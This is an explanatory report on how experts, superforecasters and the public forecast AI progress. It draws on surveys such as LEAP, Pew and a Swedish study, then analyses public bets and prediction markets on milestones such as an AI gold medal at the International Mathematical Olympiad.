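A value of 1 would mean that every expert expected more progress than every lay person, and 0 would mean that neither group tended to expect more. Across the 68 forecasts, the value was 0.16. If there were no ties, the expert expected more progress in 58% of the possible pairs of one expert and one lay person, and the lay person expected more in 42%.

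Two groups' forecasts can overlap a lot even when their medians are far apart. The public's median forecast for AI-assisted work hours in 2030 was little more than half the experts', yet Cliff's delta was only 0.29. This means that if one expert and one member of the public were picked at random, the member of the public would have given the higher figure up to 35% of the time.

### Where the gap is wide, narrow or reversed

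One of LEAP's broadest questions uses American forecaster Nate Silver's ten-level scale, which ranks technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity is at level 8 ("technology of the century"), the printing press is at level 9 ("technology of the millennium"), and the rise of humans is at level 10. Respondents divided 100% probability among the levels AI might reach by 2040.

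The table compares the groups on this and other questions. The figures for Silver's scale are averages and the rest are medians. The last two rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, which reports a survey from late 2025.

| Forecast | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI is at least a "technology of the century" by 2040 | 63% | 43% |
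| Chance that it is at least a "technology of the millennium" by 2040 | 32% | 22% |
| Share of papers in physics, materials science and medicine that use or study AI in 2030 | About 30% | About 20% |
| AI-discovered drugs' share of sales of recently approved US drugs in 2027 | 1.6% | 2.5% |
| The same in 2040 | 25% | 15% |
| Capacity of the world's largest data centres at the end of 2030 | 92 GW | 83 GW |
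| Even chance that three companies with five or fewer staff are each worth $10 billion | 2032 | 2031 |

The 20-point gap on the "technology of the century" is among the widest. The gap on scientific papers is less certain, because Murphy and colleagues' footnotes give figures that would put the two groups much closer together: 32–37% for the experts and 27–30% for the public, depending on the field.

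The groups gave similar forecasts for data centre capacity, which was 36 GW in 2024. Both expected it to more than double, and both medians were within the International Energy Agency's projected range of 62–108 GW. Data centres take years to plan and build, so people can estimate 2030 capacity from announced projects without judging how capable AI will be. The experts also expected AI to use 7% of US electricity in 2030 and 12% in 2040, up from about 1%.

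The public's median forecast for AI-discovered drugs was higher than the experts' for 2027, not significantly different for 2030, and lower for 2040. The experts' low figure for 2027 probably reflects what they knew about drug approval. One expert wrote that approval typically takes over ten years and that no AI-discovered drug seemed to have started the final stage of trials. Someone who had never thought about trials might reasonably have guessed a higher figure. New drugs have time to be approved by 2040, so the forecast for that year depends much more on how useful AI will be.

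The public was also slightly more optimistic about the "rapid progress" scenario for 2030. On average, members of the public expected 26% of the panel to choose it, while experts expected 23%. The public may have expected AI to improve quickly but to change work and transport less than experts expected. They may also have been guessing at the opinions of a panel they knew little about.

### Superforecasters and the four expert fields

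Superforecasters and experts did not differ significantly in 47 of the 68 cases (69%). Superforecasters predicted less progress in 18 cases and more in the other three, which were all answers to the question about drug sales in 2040. Their median for that question was 45%, against the experts' 25%. One possible reason is that the question counts drugs discovered with AI methods available after 2022. Someone who expects every laboratory to use such methods by 2040 could give a high figure without expecting AI to become much more capable.

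The superforecasters were more cautious than the experts about AI's overall impact on society, its electricity use and, above all, robotaxis. But Cliff's delta between experts and superforecasters was about 0.10 overall, not far below the 0.16 between experts and the public. The contrast looks greater in the share of forecasts that did not differ significantly from the experts', which was 69% for superforecasters and 9% for the public.

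Much of this is due to group size. A difference counts as significant if chance alone would produce one so large less than 5% of the time. For groups of $n$ and $m$ people with few tied answers, Cliff's delta has to be larger than roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{n+m+1}{3nm}} .$$

| Groups in the second survey | People | Smallest significant delta |
|---|---|---|
| Experts and public | 277 and 1,022 | 0.08 |
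| Experts and superforecasters | 277 and 58 | 0.16 |
| Two fields of experts | About 60 each | 0.21 |

A gap between experts and superforecasters therefore has to be twice as large as one between experts and the public to be detected. The superforecasters do seem closer to the experts than the public is, but by less than the counts suggest.

The same problem affects comparisons among computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers. Only 32 of 408 pairwise comparisons (7.8%) were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about 20. With 60 people in each field, a single comparison would usually miss a gap as large as the one between experts and the public. But if the fields typically differed by that much, about a third of the comparisons should still have been significant. So the fields probably hold similar views, despite the common belief that economists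 doubt AI and company staff oversell it.

Individual experts disagree far more than the groups do. A quarter of them expected AI-discovered drugs to account for at least half of sales in 2040, and another quarter expected 10% or less. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the total variation in the experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and about half from each expert's uncertainty about their own answer. Among the public, this uncertainty accounted for only 37%. The public's ranges were narrow compared with how much people disagreed with one another, which suggests that many were too sure of their answers.

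### Reasons for fast and slow forecasts

Respondents also explain their forecasts in writing, and wrote 1.7 million words in the first three surveys. Murphy and colleagues mostly summarise the experts' explanations, sorted by whether the forecast was high or low. These summaries are therefore better evidence of why experts disagree with each other than of why the public expects less.

Experts with high forecasts tended to extend recent trends. They pointed out that the share of scientific papers involving AI had roughly tripled between 2018 and 2022, before ChatGPT existed. On electricity, they cited AI companies' announced spending plans and the rivalry between the United States and China. Some also expected AI to speed up AI research, which would make progress faster than any past trend.

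Those with low forecasts often thought the trends would soon flatten. Some said that today's language models could not produce deep new ideas and that much more progress would require a different kind of AI. Others accepted that AI would improve but expected something else to hold it back, such as a shortage of electricity, slow permits for data centres or scientists' distrust of systems that make things up. One expert compared the economy to shipping, where a blocked canal costs more when ships are much faster. The expert thought AI would expose thousands of such bottlenecks as it sped up the work around them.

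The bottleneck argument has held up better so far than the claim that AI itself would stall. For example, robotaxis are spreading more slowly than the experts expected. But Todd (2026) reports in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI has already exceeded most of the panel's forecasts on hard mathematics and programming tests. Todd is on the panel and says his own forecasts were among those that were too low.

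The experts often drew opposite conclusions from the same facts. One thought progress in the two and a half years since ChatGPT's release gave no reason to expect rapid progress in the next five years. Another called progress over roughly the same period "qualitatively immense" and expected highly autonomous systems. So the panel's disagreements can't all come from some experts being better informed than others.

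The experts were similarly divided over employment. The median expert expected the number of white-collar jobs in the United States to grow by 2% between the start of 2025 and the end of 2030, compared with 6.8% if the recent trend continued. The more hopeful experts argued that earlier technologies had changed office work without shrinking it. The others replied that language models are good at writing and analysing data. Murphy and colleagues left this question out of the 68 forecasts because it isn't clear whether more AI progress would mean more jobs or fewer.

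### How the same people changed their minds

In April and May 2026, LEAP repeated its question about Silver's scale for the first time. Surveys that track expert opinion usually draw a new sample each time, so a change in the result may only mean that different people answered. Sarma and colleagues see asking the same panel again as a way to tell real changes of opinion from noise and to find out which experts respond best to new evidence.

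The Forecasting Research Institute calculated each person's expected level by weighting each level by the probability that person gave it. The table shows the averages for people who answered both times, including 264 experts and superforecasters.

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

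A rise of 0.20 is equivalent to everyone moving 20 percentage points of probability from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century". The superforecasters moved about twice as far. In 2025 they were almost exactly halfway between the experts and the public, but by the following spring they were 0.17 below the experts and 0.64 above the public. Their most common first choice had changed from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century".

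AI's progress over those nine months is the obvious explanation for the convergence, but the superforecasters may also have been influenced by the experts' opinions. The institute published the first results in November 2025, so the superforecasters could have seen that the experts expected more and adjusted their answers.

Individual answers were also noisy. Although 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% rose by more than a level and 11% fell by more than a level. No AI news in those months seems to justify so large a fall, so some of those people probably interpreted the scale differently the second time. Such errors tend to cancel out in a group's average, which makes the averages much better evidence than any one person's change.

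On some other questions in the same survey, the superforecasters were no longer more cautious than the experts. Their median date for most of the panel agreeing that AGI exists, assuming this happens before 2100, was 2047, three years earlier than the experts'. They also expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks sooner than the experts did. LEAP had not asked these questions before, so it is unclear from the answers when the superforecasters' views changed.

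### Forecasts of harm and benefit

The public also expects less harm from AI than the other two groups do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June that asked how likely AI is to cause an event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster said 70%, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%. Respondents thought the most likely causes were cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

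That seems to conflict with Pew's survey, in which the public was more likely than the experts to expect AI to cause major harm. Recruitment may explain part of the difference, since the members of the public in LEAP are unusually positive about AI. But Pew also let respondents decide what "major harm" meant, and many may have been thinking of lost jobs or misinformation. Fifty deaths is a low threshold among eight billion people over 25 years. The experts and superforecasters may have thought about how often accidents of that size happen, while the public pictured a disaster.

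Experts and superforecasters both gave even odds that such an event, if it happens, will happen by 2035. Multiplying the medians puts the overall chance by that date at roughly 31% for the experts and 35% for the superforecasters.

Experts and superforecasters also gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order didn't settle the question, because Anthropic had already released both models and LEAP's resolution criteria require a restriction on the first public release.

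In several of the 2026 questions, LEAP asked for one forecast if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and another if it is rapid. The median expert gave a 2% chance in the slow case, and 10% in the rapid one, that AI will cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. These pairs show how much an expert's concern depends on the speed of progress. But LEAP can score at most one forecast in each pair, because only one scenario can happen.

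The pairs also help to explain why the groups differ. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid, compared with about 2.5 million in 2023. The public and the superforecasters also expected fewer deaths with rapid progress, but each group's two figures were closer together. Everyone was asked to assume the same rates of AI progress, so doubts about AI's capabilities can't easily explain that difference. The public and the superforecasters seem to expect less benefit to patients from the same AI progress than the experts do. Many respondents argued that poverty and weak health systems, more than a lack of treatments, keep deaths from these diseases high.

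## How AI use and technical knowledge shape lay forecasts

LEAP's public respondents usually expect less progress than its experts do. Surveys only partly support the idea that they would expect more if they used AI more often or understood it better. Higher expectations would also not always make their forecasts more accurate. They would improve forecasts that were too low but worsen those that were too high, as the public's forecast for robotaxis in 2027 probably was.

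### Technical knowledge and expected dates

The 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults allows an early comparison, since 195 of them had a degree in computer science or engineering. GovAI reports the average probability that people with and without such a degree gave to human-level AI.

| By | Computer science or engineering degree | No such degree |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 48% | 55% |
| 2038 | 67% | 71% |
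| 2068 | 69% | 81% |

People with these degrees expected human-level AI later than the rest of the public did. The average probability they gave was only two points higher for 2068 than for 2038, so some of them probably doubted that it would ever happen. The true gap between the two groups may be a little wider, because filling in missing answers with the overall average pulls the groups together. Even so, a general technical education does not seem to lead people to forecast as AI researchers do. The graduates were much closer to the rest of the public than to the researchers, who in 2019 gave human-level AI a 5% chance of arriving by 2030.

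In the same survey, people with computer science or programming experience expected human-level AI later than others did, but were more supportive of developing it.

A more recent survey found almost no link between knowledge and timing. Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) surveyed a random sample of Swedish adults between June and October 2024 for *When Will AI Transform Society?*, with 1,026 respondents and a response rate of 25%. Respondents said whether AI would lead to each of six developments, and those who said yes chose a period, from "less than 1 year" to "more than 20 years". One of the six was computers or robots that could do all types of jobs as well as humans. Only 28% thought this would ever happen, and about 13% expected it within ten years.

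Respondents also rated their own knowledge of AI. These ratings had almost no correlation (0.02) with when people expected machines that could do every job. Of the six developments tested, the only statistically significant correlation was for superintelligent machines beyond human control, which people with more self-rated knowledge expected slightly later. That correlation was 0.14, which accounts for about 2% of the variation in dates. With six tests, there would be roughly a one-in-four chance of at least one significant result even if knowledge made no difference.

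These correlations appear to cover only people who expected the development to happen at some point. They leave out the 72% who thought machines would never do every job, so they can't show whether knowledge makes people more likely to expect such machines at all.

Fors Connolly and colleagues provide a partial answer by sorting respondents into three groups by their yes-or-no answers on the other five developments. The smallest group, the sceptics, made up 11% of the sample and expected few large effects, good or bad. Only a third of them expected major medical breakthroughs, compared with 96% of the largest and most optimistic group. People who rated their knowledge highly had 2.8 times the odds of being in the optimistic group rather than the sceptical one. So they were less likely to dismiss AI altogether, even though they didn't expect faster progress. But self-ratings may measure confidence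 as much as knowledge.

### Use, age and gender

There is less evidence about how AI use shapes forecasts. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) asked 5,119 American adults about their use of chatbots and AI's future effects. It compared opinions by age, gender and race, but not by how much people used chatbots.

Age is a rough stand-in for AI use, since 57% of adults under 50 use ChatGPT, compared with 28% of older adults. The table shows the share of each age group who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over 20 years, using figures from McClain and Park.

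| Age | 2024 | 2026 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 61% | 73% | +12 |
| 30–49 | 66% | 74% | +8 |
| 50–64 | 69% | 72% | +3 |
| 65 and over | 58% | 63% | +5 |

The largest rises were among people under 50, which would make sense if using AI convinces people that it can do a lot of work. But younger people also have more of their careers ahead of them and more reason to follow news about hiring, so the pattern could appear even if using chatbots changed nobody's mind. The age groups that use AI most are also not the most positive about it. Gottfried and colleagues found that adults under 30 were more likely than older people to expect AI to be bad for both society and themselves.

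Among people in Sweden who expected AI to cause a very large rise in unemployment, older people tended to expect it slightly sooner than younger people did. This is consistent with Pew's American figures, because Pew asked whether jobs would disappear, not when. Older people may be less likely to expect job losses but more likely to think that any losses will come soon.

Men and women seem to disagree more about AI's benefits than about how soon it will advance. In its 2024 survey, Pew Research Center found that 54% of American men and 34% of American women expected AI to have a positive effect on medical care. Fors Connolly and colleagues found no significant relationship between gender and the expected date of any of the six developments in their survey, including medical breakthroughs. The two surveys covered different countries, so comparing them provides only weak evidence.

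### What people learn from using AI

Using a chatbot could raise people's expectations by showing them what it can do. Gottfried and colleagues found that 30% of all American adults said chatbots helped their productivity, while 5% said they hurt it. About half of adults use chatbots, which implies that roughly six in ten users find they help. Yet in 2024 only 17% of the public had thought AI extremely or very likely to make humans more productive over the next 20 years.

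Using chatbots may have changed some people's expectations, but people who find them useful keep using them and people who don't may stop. Most current users would then be satisfied even if chatbot use had no effect on expectations.

Using AI could also lower expectations by exposing its mistakes. Most non-users told Pew that possible inaccuracies were a reason for not using AI, although more of them named a lack of interest as a major reason. Some may have tried a chatbot and given up, while others had probably only heard about its errors. But even someone who sees today's model give a wrong answer might still expect the next one to do better.

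A third possibility is that people judge AI by an old or free model. Someone who tried ChatGPT in early 2023 and hasn't used it since would have an outdated idea of what AI can do. Gottfried and colleagues report which brands people use, but a brand name doesn't show whether someone pays for a stronger version or when they last used it.

LEAP offers an indirect test, because Murphy and colleagues show respondents recent data alongside each question. In April 2026, AI could complete 1.5-hour software tasks with 80% success. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the public's median forecast for the end of the year was 3 hours, close to the experts', but the public's median date for eight-hour tasks was 2037, seven years later than the experts'.

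Going from 3 hours to 8 takes $\log_2(8/3) \approx 1.4$ doublings. The public's medians imply one doubling in about eight months, followed by 1.4 doublings in roughly ten years. An outdated idea of current AI can't easily explain this, since the public's near-term forecast was similar to the experts'. Many respondents may have expected progress to slow sharply, or they may have answered the two questions without comparing them.

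### Does knowledge make AI seem less magical?

People who know how a language model works may be less impressed when it tells a joke. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) tested this idea in seven studies, reported in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*. In most of them, participants took a multiple-choice test of AI knowledge, which is better evidence than a self-rating. They also answered questions about their willingness to use AI, which the researchers call receptivity.

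In a study of 1,006 people chosen to resemble the US population, the median participant got 13 of 25 questions right. People with lower scores were more willing to let AI, instead of a person, do tasks such as creating a recipe or a funny story. They were also more likely to agree that AI seemed magical, and this perception statistically explained part of their greater willingness.

In another study, of 401 online workers, people with lower scores reported using AI tools more often over the previous six months. So frequent users are not necessarily well informed, and treating use and knowledge as the same thing in a survey could lead to wrong estimates of both their effects.

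A study of 1,000 people came closest to measuring expectations. Participants rated how capable AI was of seven tasks, including composing a song, writing a news article and piloting a plane. Those with lower scores saw AI as more magical but *less* capable. The link with capability was weak, with a correlation of about 0.15 calculated from the published test statistic:

$$r = \frac{t}{\sqrt{t^2 + df}} = \frac{4.94}{\sqrt{4.94^2 + 998}} \approx 0.15 .$$

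Here $t$ is the test statistic and $df$ is the number of participants minus two. Knowing more about AI seems to make it less magical, but doesn't necessarily lower people's forecasts. If anything, the people who knew more thought AI could already do more.

In the last study, people with lower scores were more willing to let AI do tasks that seem to need human qualities, such as writing an opinionated editorial, while people with higher scores were more willing to let it do tasks such as checking facts.

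The closest thing to a forecast in Tully and colleagues' studies was agreement with the Ipsos statement that AI will profoundly change daily life within three to five years. They did not ask for dates or probabilities. Across 27 countries, fewer people agreed where AI skills were more common. But the researchers measured those skills from job titles, online programming activity and coursework, which show little about what a typical respondent knew. They also averaged the statement with three others to measure each country's overall receptivity to AI. The link between receptivity and AI skills shrank by about 40% when they adjusted for health, education and income. They did not teach anyone about AI, so their studies can't show that learning about it changes people's views.

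### Experiments that give people information

Experiments can separate the effect of information from enthusiasts' tendency to seek it out. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes one that Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran with 2,440 American adults in March 2024. They randomly divided participants into four groups. Three groups read that AI capable of replacing workers in many professions would arrive in 2026, 2030 and 2060, respectively, and the fourth read no date. Everyone then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's.

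Participants who read about recent progress predicted automation somewhat sooner, but the date they read made little difference to their forecasts. Only the 2060 date significantly increased worry about losing a job. The researchers suggest that people may have found 2060 more believable than the earlier dates. Each group had about 600 people, so the experiment would probably have detected a large effect but could have missed a small one.

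Information about a person's own occupation may matter more. *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), a study of employers' plans for AI, reviews two earlier experiments with workers. Lergetporer and colleagues (2023) found that workers underestimated how easily machines could do their jobs and changed their training plans when they were given estimates of this. Golin and Rauh (2022) found that similar information increased support for redistributing income but had little effect on plans to retrain.

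All three experiments gave people written claims about automation. None had participants watch a current AI system do their work and then make new forecasts, which might be much more persuasive than reading an expert's prediction. A better test would give a randomly chosen half of a group of non-users access to a leading model for a month, then ask the whole group for dated forecasts. Any difference between the halves would be due to the experience, because people would be assigned the model at random rather than choosing it out of enthusiasm.

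### Who forecasts better

LEAP's public respondents who had forecast accurately in other studies did not consistently expect more or less AI progress than those who had forecast badly. Less accurate respondents tended to give higher forecasts for AI in drug discovery, robotaxis, electricity use and the Millennium Prize Problems, while more accurate respondents tended to give higher forecasts for investment in AI and use of AI companions. The accurate respondents' lower forecasts for robotaxis look better so far, but this is only one question.

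Murphy and colleagues describe all these relationships as weak, with correlations between −0.2 and 0.27. Yet the strongest, 0.27, is about as large as the typical gap between experts and the public. If the scores and forecasts roughly follow a bell curve, the less accurate of two randomly chosen people would give the higher forecast about 59% of the time. When an expert is paired with a member of the public, the expert expects more progress about 58% of the time.

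This comparison concerns general forecasting skill, which someone could have without ever using a chatbot. No published study seems to have compared the accuracy of lay forecasts of AI milestones by how often the forecasters use AI or how much they know about it. Such a study would need to record which models people had used before forecasting. It would also need some questions on which the public expected too little progress and others on which it expected too much. Otherwise, heavy users could appear more accurate just because they expected more progress on every question.

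Pew has one checkable forecast from people who don't use chatbots, although it concerns their own behaviour. In February 2026, 5% of non-users thought it highly likely that they would use a chatbot within a year, and another 16% thought it somewhat likely. Between August 2024 and February 2026, the share of American adults who did not use chatbots fell from 67% to 51%, which is equivalent to about 17% of non-users starting each year. The earlier survey asked whether people had *ever* used one, so the true rate may be higher. If that rate continues, the combined 21% will have been a fairly good guide to how many non-users start, though the remaining non-users may be more reluctant than those who have already started.

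## Bets and prediction markets on AI milestones

People who bet on a forecast lose their stake if they are wrong, unlike survey respondents, and the odds they accept imply a minimum or maximum probability for the event. Prediction markets let anyone trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. A contract's price is usually read as the event's probability, but it also depends on the contract's rules. In the months before the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, prices for an AI gold medal ranged from 30% to 82%, and much of the difference probably came from differences in those rules.

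### From a price to a probability

Around April 2025, Kalshi's market *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* offered a contract for 30¢ that would pay $1 if an AI won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad before 2026. Ignoring costs, a buyer would profit on average if the true chance was above 30%.

Costs blur this. Suppose someone bought 100 contracts. Kalshi's usual fee at the time was 7¢ per contract, multiplied by the price and by one minus the price. The buyer also gave up the interest the money could have earned until the end of the year, here taken as 4% a year for eight and a half months. In dollars, the costs were

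$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Contracts: } & 100 \times 0.30 = 30.00\\
\text{Fee: } & 0.07 \times 100 \times 0.30 \times 0.70 = 1.47\\
\text{Lost interest: } & 31.47 \times 0.04 \times \tfrac{8.5}{12} \approx 0.89 .
\end{aligned}
$$

The total is $32.36 for a possible payout of $100, so buying made sense only for someone who put the chance above 32.4%. By the same calculation, betting against gold at 70¢ made sense only for someone who put the chance below 26.5%. Anyone whose estimate lay between those figures had no reason to trade, so the price was a guide to within about three points either way. Some exchanges pay interest on open positions, which narrows the range.

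Waiting matters much more when the deadline is distant. Imagine that everyone agrees an event has a 2% chance of happening within four years. A contract that pays $1 if it *doesn't* happen is then worth

$$\frac{0.98}{1.04^4}\approx 0.84$$

today. Nobody would pay more than 84¢ for it, so the price of the opposite contract could stay as high as 16¢ without giving anyone a reason to correct it. Small probabilities of distant events are therefore the prices to trust least.

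Kalshi and Polymarket both take real money. Kalshi is a US-regulated exchange, while Polymarket's customers trade in a cryptocurrency. Manifold uses play money called mana, so its traders compete mainly for standing on the site. Waiting for a bet to resolve is still a drawback, and one trader who bet against Olympiad gold in 2022 complained that the stake would be locked up for years. Metaculus has no trading. It combines its users' forecasts into one figure and scores each user afterwards.

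### Christiano and Yudkowsky on the Olympiad

In 2021, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning that advanced AI could kill everyone, argued about whether AI would advance smoothly or in sudden jumps. They looked for a near-term event on which they disagreed. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records their forecasts for the International Mathematical Olympiads from 2022 to 2025. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before one of these Olympiads would be able to win gold at it, while Yudkowsky said "at least 16%". Christiano also gave a 4% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem at one of them.

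They staked credibility instead of money. If AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain one "bit" of credit, meaning that someone who had trusted the two equally should now trust him twice as much. If it did not, Christiano would gain about an eighth of a bit:

$$
\log_2\frac{0.16}{0.08}=1, \qquad \log_2\frac{0.92}{0.84}\approx 0.13 .
$$

Yudkowsky won the bet in July 2025, when Google and OpenAI each announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, just enough for gold. But he had also thought an AI gold unlikely, and Christiano had warned that neither of them had studied the question carefully enough for the result to change anyone's mind much.

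The Olympiad also went roughly as Christiano had said it might if he lost. He thought gold was more likely than a solution to the hardest problem because AI had four attempts and might get an easy set of problems. The research group Epoch AI argues in *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already do, while the sixth was much harder than anything it had solved. Yudkowsky still deserves credit for the forecast, since he gave the event twice Christiano's probability and it happened. The result is weaker evidence on their larger argument about sudden jumps.

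### Caplan and Barnett on economics exams

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, gave ChatGPT his latest labour economics midterm and marked its answers a D. He thought at least 95% of new technologies are greatly overhyped, and he had won 24 public bets in a row, according to Matthew Barnett's *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*. Barnett, who studied AI trends at Epoch AI, challenged him.

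*AI Bet!* describes an even-money $500 bet between Caplan and Barnett. By 30 January 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice, which may take each exam once. Barnett wins if the AI gets an A or A-minus on at least five, and otherwise Caplan wins. Barnett can appeal against unfair marking to another economist, Alex Tabarrok.

Barnett paid his $500 in advance in January 2023, and the two men adjusted the terms for expected inflation. Paying in advance makes the odds less even than they look. Invested at 4% a year, $500 grows to about $633 by 2029. If a win returns Barnett's stake plus $500, he needed to think his chance of winning was above 63% for the bet to be worthwhile.

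GPT-4 came out two months later and scored 73 out of 100, an A that would have been the fourth-best mark in the class. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan wrote that he would have expected a C that year, a B in three years and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. If each of six exams had an independent even chance of an A, the chance of at least five As would be $7/64$, or 11%. Exams taken by the same AI aren't independent, so the chance his expectations implied was probably somewhat higher. After seeing GPT-4's answers, he gave himself only a 10–15% chance of winning, "via luck".

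Caplan had suspected that GPT-4 had seen his answers online. But he reported in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* that it also got an A on a new exam in autumn 2023, scoring 74 when an A required 50. The deadline is still two years away, but Barnett is almost certain to win. By early 2025, traders on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* page were giving Caplan a 7% chance.

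That page was mainly about a bet that Barnett lost. In 2022 he and another researcher, Tamay Besiroglu, bet against fast progress on a list of AI milestones, and both paid up early. One of them explained on the page that extending past trends would have shown they were likely to lose. Barnett underestimated AI in that bet and, within a year, won another against someone who underestimated it more.

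### Gary Marcus against Brundage and Musk

The best-known sceptic to put money on his views is Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of generative AI. On 30 December 2024 he made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had just left OpenAI. The bet, which they set out in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, covers ten tasks, including following the plot of a new film, writing legal briefs without inventing cases, producing 10,000 lines of bug-free code, writing a Pulitzer-calibre book and making a Nobel-calibre discovery. If AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses; otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses.

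For Brundage to break even, his chance of winning has to be

$$\frac{20{,}000}{20{,}000+2{,}000}\approx 91\% .$$

Marcus, however, would come out ahead on average if he thought AI had less than a 91% chance, so his side of the odds is almost no evidence of what he believes. The two added a note asking readers not to infer his beliefs. Losing also costs each of them little, because both have promised to donate the full amount whoever wins, so the result affects only the choice of charity. In about January 2025, the 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance.

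A forum thread, *On Progress Toward AGI*, quotes Marcus as writing in about September 2026 that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. The judges will instead consider whether each task is feasible at modest cost, even if nobody has attempted it. They may well disagree with him about the task of turning written proofs into a form a computer can check.

Elon Musk has never accepted Marcus's offers to bet on his AI forecasts. In June 2022, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, offered to bet against Musk's suggestion that AI as flexible as a person would exist by 2029. In April 2024, Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet $1 million against this, and an investor offered to raise the stake to $10 million (Marcus, in *$10 million says we won’t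 see human-superior AGI*). Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, counts that forecast as a failure and reports offering another $1 million against Musk's next forecast, that AI would be superhuman at all digital work by the end of 2027. Musk may not have thought bets worth a tiny part of his fortune deserved his attention, so his silence is poor evidence that he doubted his forecasts.

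### The Olympiad markets

Traders could bet on the 2025 Olympiad under several sets of rules, and the rules turned out to matter more than the mathematics.

| Contract | What had to happen | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold, on the Christiano–Yudkowsky bet | An AI built before the Olympiad is able to win gold | Yes |
| Manifold, on the 2025 Olympiad | A gold-level score within human time limits, reported within a month | Google and OpenAI announced such scores in July |
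| Manifold, on public models | A model available to the public beforehand wins gold | No |
| Polymarket | One of two named prize bodies shows that an AI has won | "Yes" almost worthless at the last trades |

In about spring 2025, Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, the market for the Christiano–Yudkowsky bet, traded at 82%. Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad (IMO)* traded at 52%, down from 69% in an earlier snapshot. Traders on the second market were arguing about leading language models' scores of under 5% on the US qualifying olympiad, and about a new Google model that had since scored around 25%.

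The first market's title referred to the end of 2025, and some traders took that as the deadline for building the AI. Christiano explained on the Manifold page that his prediction covered only an AI built before the Olympiad. After OpenAI announced its result on 19 July, the price rose to 93%, and the market settled as "yes" once Christiano agreed that he had lost.

One trader noticed that real-money markets were at 30% when Manifold was at 70%. Another trader suggested that this was because the real-money contracts probably required an open AI model, so the gap doesn't necessarily show that people bet more carefully with real money. Kalshi's rules relied on confirmation from the IMO Grand Challenge committee and XTX Markets, a trading firm that funds a prize for publicly shared models. If both prices were right, a gold-level result had about a $0.30/0.70 \approx 43\%$ chance of also satisfying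 those two bodies.

In Polymarket's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025*, this distinction could have cost traders their whole stake even if they had correctly predicted AI's mathematical performance. The market's rules named similar prize bodies, and the last recorded trades priced "yes" at a tenth of a cent, although AI had reached the gold standard in July. In total, 929 people traded about $1 million. Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* settled as "no" on 29 July for a better reason, because its creator relied on tests in which no public model came close to gold.

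Traders don't seem to have learned much from this. Polymarket's 2026 contract, *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026*, kept the same rules, yet its trading record shows "yes" at 82¢ around June.

Manifold's early prices compare well with specialists' forecasts. Soon after the market on the bet opened in 2022, one trader pushed the price from 58% down to 40%, and another later recalled buying at about 20%. Even 20% was well above the estimates in that year's forecasting tournament, where experts gave 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%. But this is one question, and a single trader could move the price by 18 points, so it didn't reflect a settled opinion.

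### Release dates, valuations and time horizons

Traders tend to be confident about release dates because companies drop hints and often release models at regular intervals. Miller (2026), in *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5*, reports that Polymarket's price for a release by 30 June was around 95% shortly before the model came out on 23 April. The forecast was right, but it was easy because the release was due within weeks and OpenAI releases models often.

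Valuations were harder to predict. Early in 2026 the US government labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and the Polymarket odds of the company reaching a $500 billion valuation that year fell from 90% to 76% before recovering to 83%, as Alexander describes in a *Mantic Monday* column. Another market, which tracked the company's expected value at its stock-market launch, fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion and then recovered. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading in November. The first market had favoured the correct outcome, but the second had underestimated the company's value by a factor of about three.

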